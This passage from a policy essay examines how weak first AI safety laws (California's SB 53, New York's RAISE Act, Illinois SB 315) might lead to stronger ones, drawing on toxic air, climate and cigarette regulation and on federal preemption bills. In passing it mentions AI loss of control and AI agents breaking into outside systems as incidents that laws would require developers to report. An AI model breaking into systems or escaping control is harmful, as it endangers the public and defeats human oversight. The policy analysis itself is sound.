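The choices were hypothetical, but the effect also appeared among the alumni, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. None of the experiments offered a choice between an AI label and a ban on dangerous models. A carbon tax also raises voters' own bills, while the cost of a safety rule for AI developers is much less visible to them, so voters may have less reason to favor a painless alternative. The easiest precaution for a legislature is to be candid about how little the first rule will achieve, as in the final experiment.

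### Toxic air pollutants

American law on toxic air pollution began with a strong rule that achieved little. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". Once the agency listed a pollutant, it had about a year to issue the limits.

Scientists could not identify a safe dose for many chemicals that cause cancer. A literal reading of the law might therefore have required zero emissions and closed whole industries. The EPA responded by listing very few pollutants, since listing one set a deadline for regulating it. In 20 years it issued standards for seven, including asbestos, mercury and benzene.

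Congress reversed the order in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its first limits on what factories could already achieve. For an existing type of plant, the limit had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent. If the cleanest 12 of 100 similar factories released an average of two grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, the other 88 had to reach about the same level. The EPA could now set a limit by measuring what the best plants released, without first knowing what dose was safe.

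Within eight years of setting each standard, the EPA had to assess the remaining risk and tighten the limits if the public still lacked an ample margin of safety. To guard against delay, Congress also required each major plant to apply for its own limit if the agency was more than 18 months late with a standard, a prospect unattractive to both companies and officials.

The EPA then issued nearly 100 standards covering 174 types of industrial source, many of them late. The reviews of remaining risk were even slower and often happened only after environmental groups sued. The agency usually accepted cancer risks well above one in a million. So the second stage has been weaker than the first, but the first achieved far more than the rule it replaced.

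A disclosure duty helped bring about the 1990 law. In 1986, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The first reports showed that factories were putting more than 2.7 billion pounds of these chemicals into the air each year. Nobody had been able to supply such a figure before, and supporters of stronger controls used it to argue for the new law. The reports were not the only cause, since a new president and a new Senate leader also favoured action.

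AI regulators could copy the technology-first approach, most easily for governance and security. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks fell furthest behind the best available practice in governance, so a rule based on the leaders' practice would require the most change there. Such a rule would require very little where the leaders themselves have no good method, as with loss of control. There are also few frontier developers to compare. The Clean Air Act bases its standards on the best five plants when a category has fewer than 30, but the best five frontier developers would be a large part of the industry.

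### What the climate research adds

Political scientists and economists have looked for sequences of climate policies in which early measures make later ones easier to pass. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Meckling, Sterner and Wagner recommend supporting clean technology first and pricing carbon later. Subsidies lower the cost of the technology and create companies that gain from stricter climate policy. When legislators later propose a carbon price, these companies lobby for it, and the price does less damage because alternatives to fossil fuels are cheaper.

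*Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw, Flachsland and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a more general method, using Germany and California as cases. The method is to identify what prevents a stricter policy now and which early measure could remove that obstacle. Obstacles include high costs, powerful groups that stand to lose, weak institutions and the worry that other countries will do nothing. A subsidy can reduce costs, for example, but it will not give a government the staff to monitor emissions.

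Europe's carbon market illustrates how weak first rules can lead to stronger ones. When it opened in 2005, governments gave companies most of their permits free, and gave out so many that the price fell almost to zero in 2007. But the market created a registry, routine measurement of emissions and penalties. Legislators later reduced the supply of permits and auctioned more of them, and in early 2023 the price passed €100 a tonne.

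Successful cases alone cannot show how often weak first rules lead to stronger ones, because some early rules are repealed. Australia began charging for carbon emissions in 2012 and repealed the charge two years later. An early policy can also create supporters who want it to stay as it is. American corn growers profit from a federal requirement to blend biofuel into petrol, and they defend it whether or not another policy would reduce emissions more.

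The first steps in the climate research also differ from most AI disclosure rules because they pay somebody. SB 53 created no obvious industry that would profit from a stricter law. An audit requirement would, since auditors would gain work and would know which parts of the rules they could not verify. Removing audits from SB 53 therefore hurts the prospects for later legislation more than it appears to. But a developer that has already paid to comply may want its rivals to face the same burden, and OpenAI asked California for stronger rules in August 2026.

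### Dickens's assessment of weak AI rules

Michael Dickens applies the question to AI in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026). He wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe, so by his standard almost every existing law is weak. He thinks such laws are good but expects them to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly by themselves. In his view, most of their value would come from making stronger laws possible, for instance by creating the monitoring that a ban would need or by revealing frightening behaviour.

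He considers whistleblower protection close to a "free win" because it costs little and could expose dangerous conduct. He sees publishing safety frameworks as a minor gain, since most leading companies already do it. He also thinks a duty to follow the frameworks might encourage companies to make only vague promises. He values incident reports less than tests of dangerous capabilities, because an incident may never occur, may go unnoticed or may come too late.

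Dickens does not assume that small laws lead to large ones. The best evidence he found was a 1983 review by Beaman and others of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a bigger one. The results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. The carbon-tax experiments are a further reason for doubt, because participants who decided on the nudge before the tax supported the tax less. He concludes that campaigners should support weak bills but put any extra effort into strong ones.

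His argument that publicly supporting SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act takes nothing away from stronger bills is less secure. He says neither was competing with a stronger bill, but the history of the RAISE Act suggests that it was.

### New York and Illinois after SB 53

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California enacted SB 53 that September. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill after legislators agreed to amendments modelled largely on California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

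SB 53, a weaker law, had become the template for a stronger bill. It seems to have displaced stricter rules, but it may also have prevented a veto that would have left no law at all. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar ban, and Hochul could have done the same without SB 53 as a milder model.

The amended Act still goes further than SB 53 in places. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the gain is limited. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post on the statute, loss of control still counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the public cannot obtain the reports under the state's records law. A break-in that hurts nobody could go unreported in New York for the same reasons as in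 California.

New York's more important addition may be its new oversight office, DIGIT. The office will publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the Act, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Large developers must register with it and send it quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. Governor Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". DIGIT had just hired its first full-time employee in September, so it is too early to judge its work. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law in November.

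Illinois then adopted a duty that California had dropped. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, two years before the audits that California legislators removed from SB 53 would have started.

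The three laws therefore became stricter in sequence, at least on reporting deadlines and audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that Illinois legislators had already passed their bill when a federal draft appeared in June, so they were not reacting to the Hugging Face break-in in July. This sequence is the best evidence that SB 53 prepared the way for stronger laws, but it includes only three laws, and over the same period AI became much more capable and legislators had other reasons to act.

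CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, describes a tighter limit on what states will pass. The most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. No state has yet enacted the ban on releasing dangerous models that was in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act.

### Federal override

Congress could now end this sequence or replace it with something stronger. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The White House would have let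 states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

An order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But Congress can override state laws by statute, and several members have proposed doing so.

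In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It included a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override covered some of the easiest rules. The draft would have replaced part of California's watermarking law with voluntary standards and overridden a law requiring summaries of training data, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). LawAI, the institute that compiled the counts of state AI laws, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but recommended against passing it as written. It wanted a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers.

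The sponsors moved in that direction with a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override state law only on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. The change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the broader version, to support the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The bill has not become law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

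Those subjects are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names as the override's targets. The bill would give a good deal in return:

- Large developers would have an independent audit every year. The very largest would also have to let a licensed verifier assess their safeguards continuously, with access to unredacted records.
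- The fine for most violations could reach $1 million a day. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on fresh findings.

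The bill also takes its computing threshold and much of its wording on catastrophes and incidents from SB 53. If Congress passes the bill, much of the text of a stronger federal law will have come from California's weak one.

But the bargain resembles the one Congress made over cigarettes in 1969, when it paired a stronger federal rule with a permanent limit on the states. The sponsors' summary gives no expiry date for the new override. If the federal law proved too weak, Illinois could not add a stricter audit and New York could not widen its definition of an incident. According to the summary, officials could raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so coverage could shrink without a new law but could not grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*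 also objects to the override, and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The effect on lawsuits is harder to predict. The bill preserves "generally applicable laws", which should protect an ordinary negligence claim. But it took more than 20 years and a Supreme Court case to settle which claims the cigarette law blocked. A developer found negligent for too little testing could argue that the verdict imposed a new safety obligation under state law.

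A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, avoids most of these problems. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November but have not yet released the text. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stricter rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the variety of state laws.

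### Features that separate the two outcomes

The cigarette and air pollution laws differed in several provisions that a legislature can choose when it writes a first rule.

| Feature | Cigarette laws | Toxic air law of 1990 | AI laws and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter state rules | Blocked for warnings and advertising | Allowed | FRONTIER Act would block them on frontier safety; SAFE AI Act would allow them |
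| Date for reconsidering | 1969, for the block on advertising warnings | Within eight years of each standard | New York's office recommends changes every year |
| Stricter duty already scheduled | None | Limits based on remaining risk | Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Consequence if officials do nothing | In 1969, the block would have lapsed | Plants must seek individual limits | None in SB 53 |

The override clause probably matters most, because it decides whether anyone else can act when the first legislature does not. Without an override, Illinois could correct an omission in California's law within a year. An override is easier to defend if it covers only duties the federal law imposes and expires unless Congress renews it. Companies would still get a single national rule for a time, and they would have a reason to resume negotiations before the override expired.

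A review is much weaker if nothing happens when officials ignore it. Legislators will receive New York's annual recommendations but can leave them unread. In 1969, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission could have required warnings in every cigarette advertisement if Congress had done nothing, so the tobacco industry needed Congress to act. The best default for a safety law is therefore one that its opponents dislike. For example, an AI law could require developers to meet the strictest security standard that any of them has published if the state has not approved a standard by a certain date.

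A later legislature can change even a fixed date. The EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before some of them would have applied, and Illinois could still delay or repeal its audit requirement before 2028.

Triggers based on events have a different weakness. A law could require audits of any developer whose agents break into an outside system, but that would give the developer a strong reason not to report the break-in. Triggers work better when the state can observe them without the developer's help, as it can with a date, a victim's report or the amount of computing power a developer has rented.
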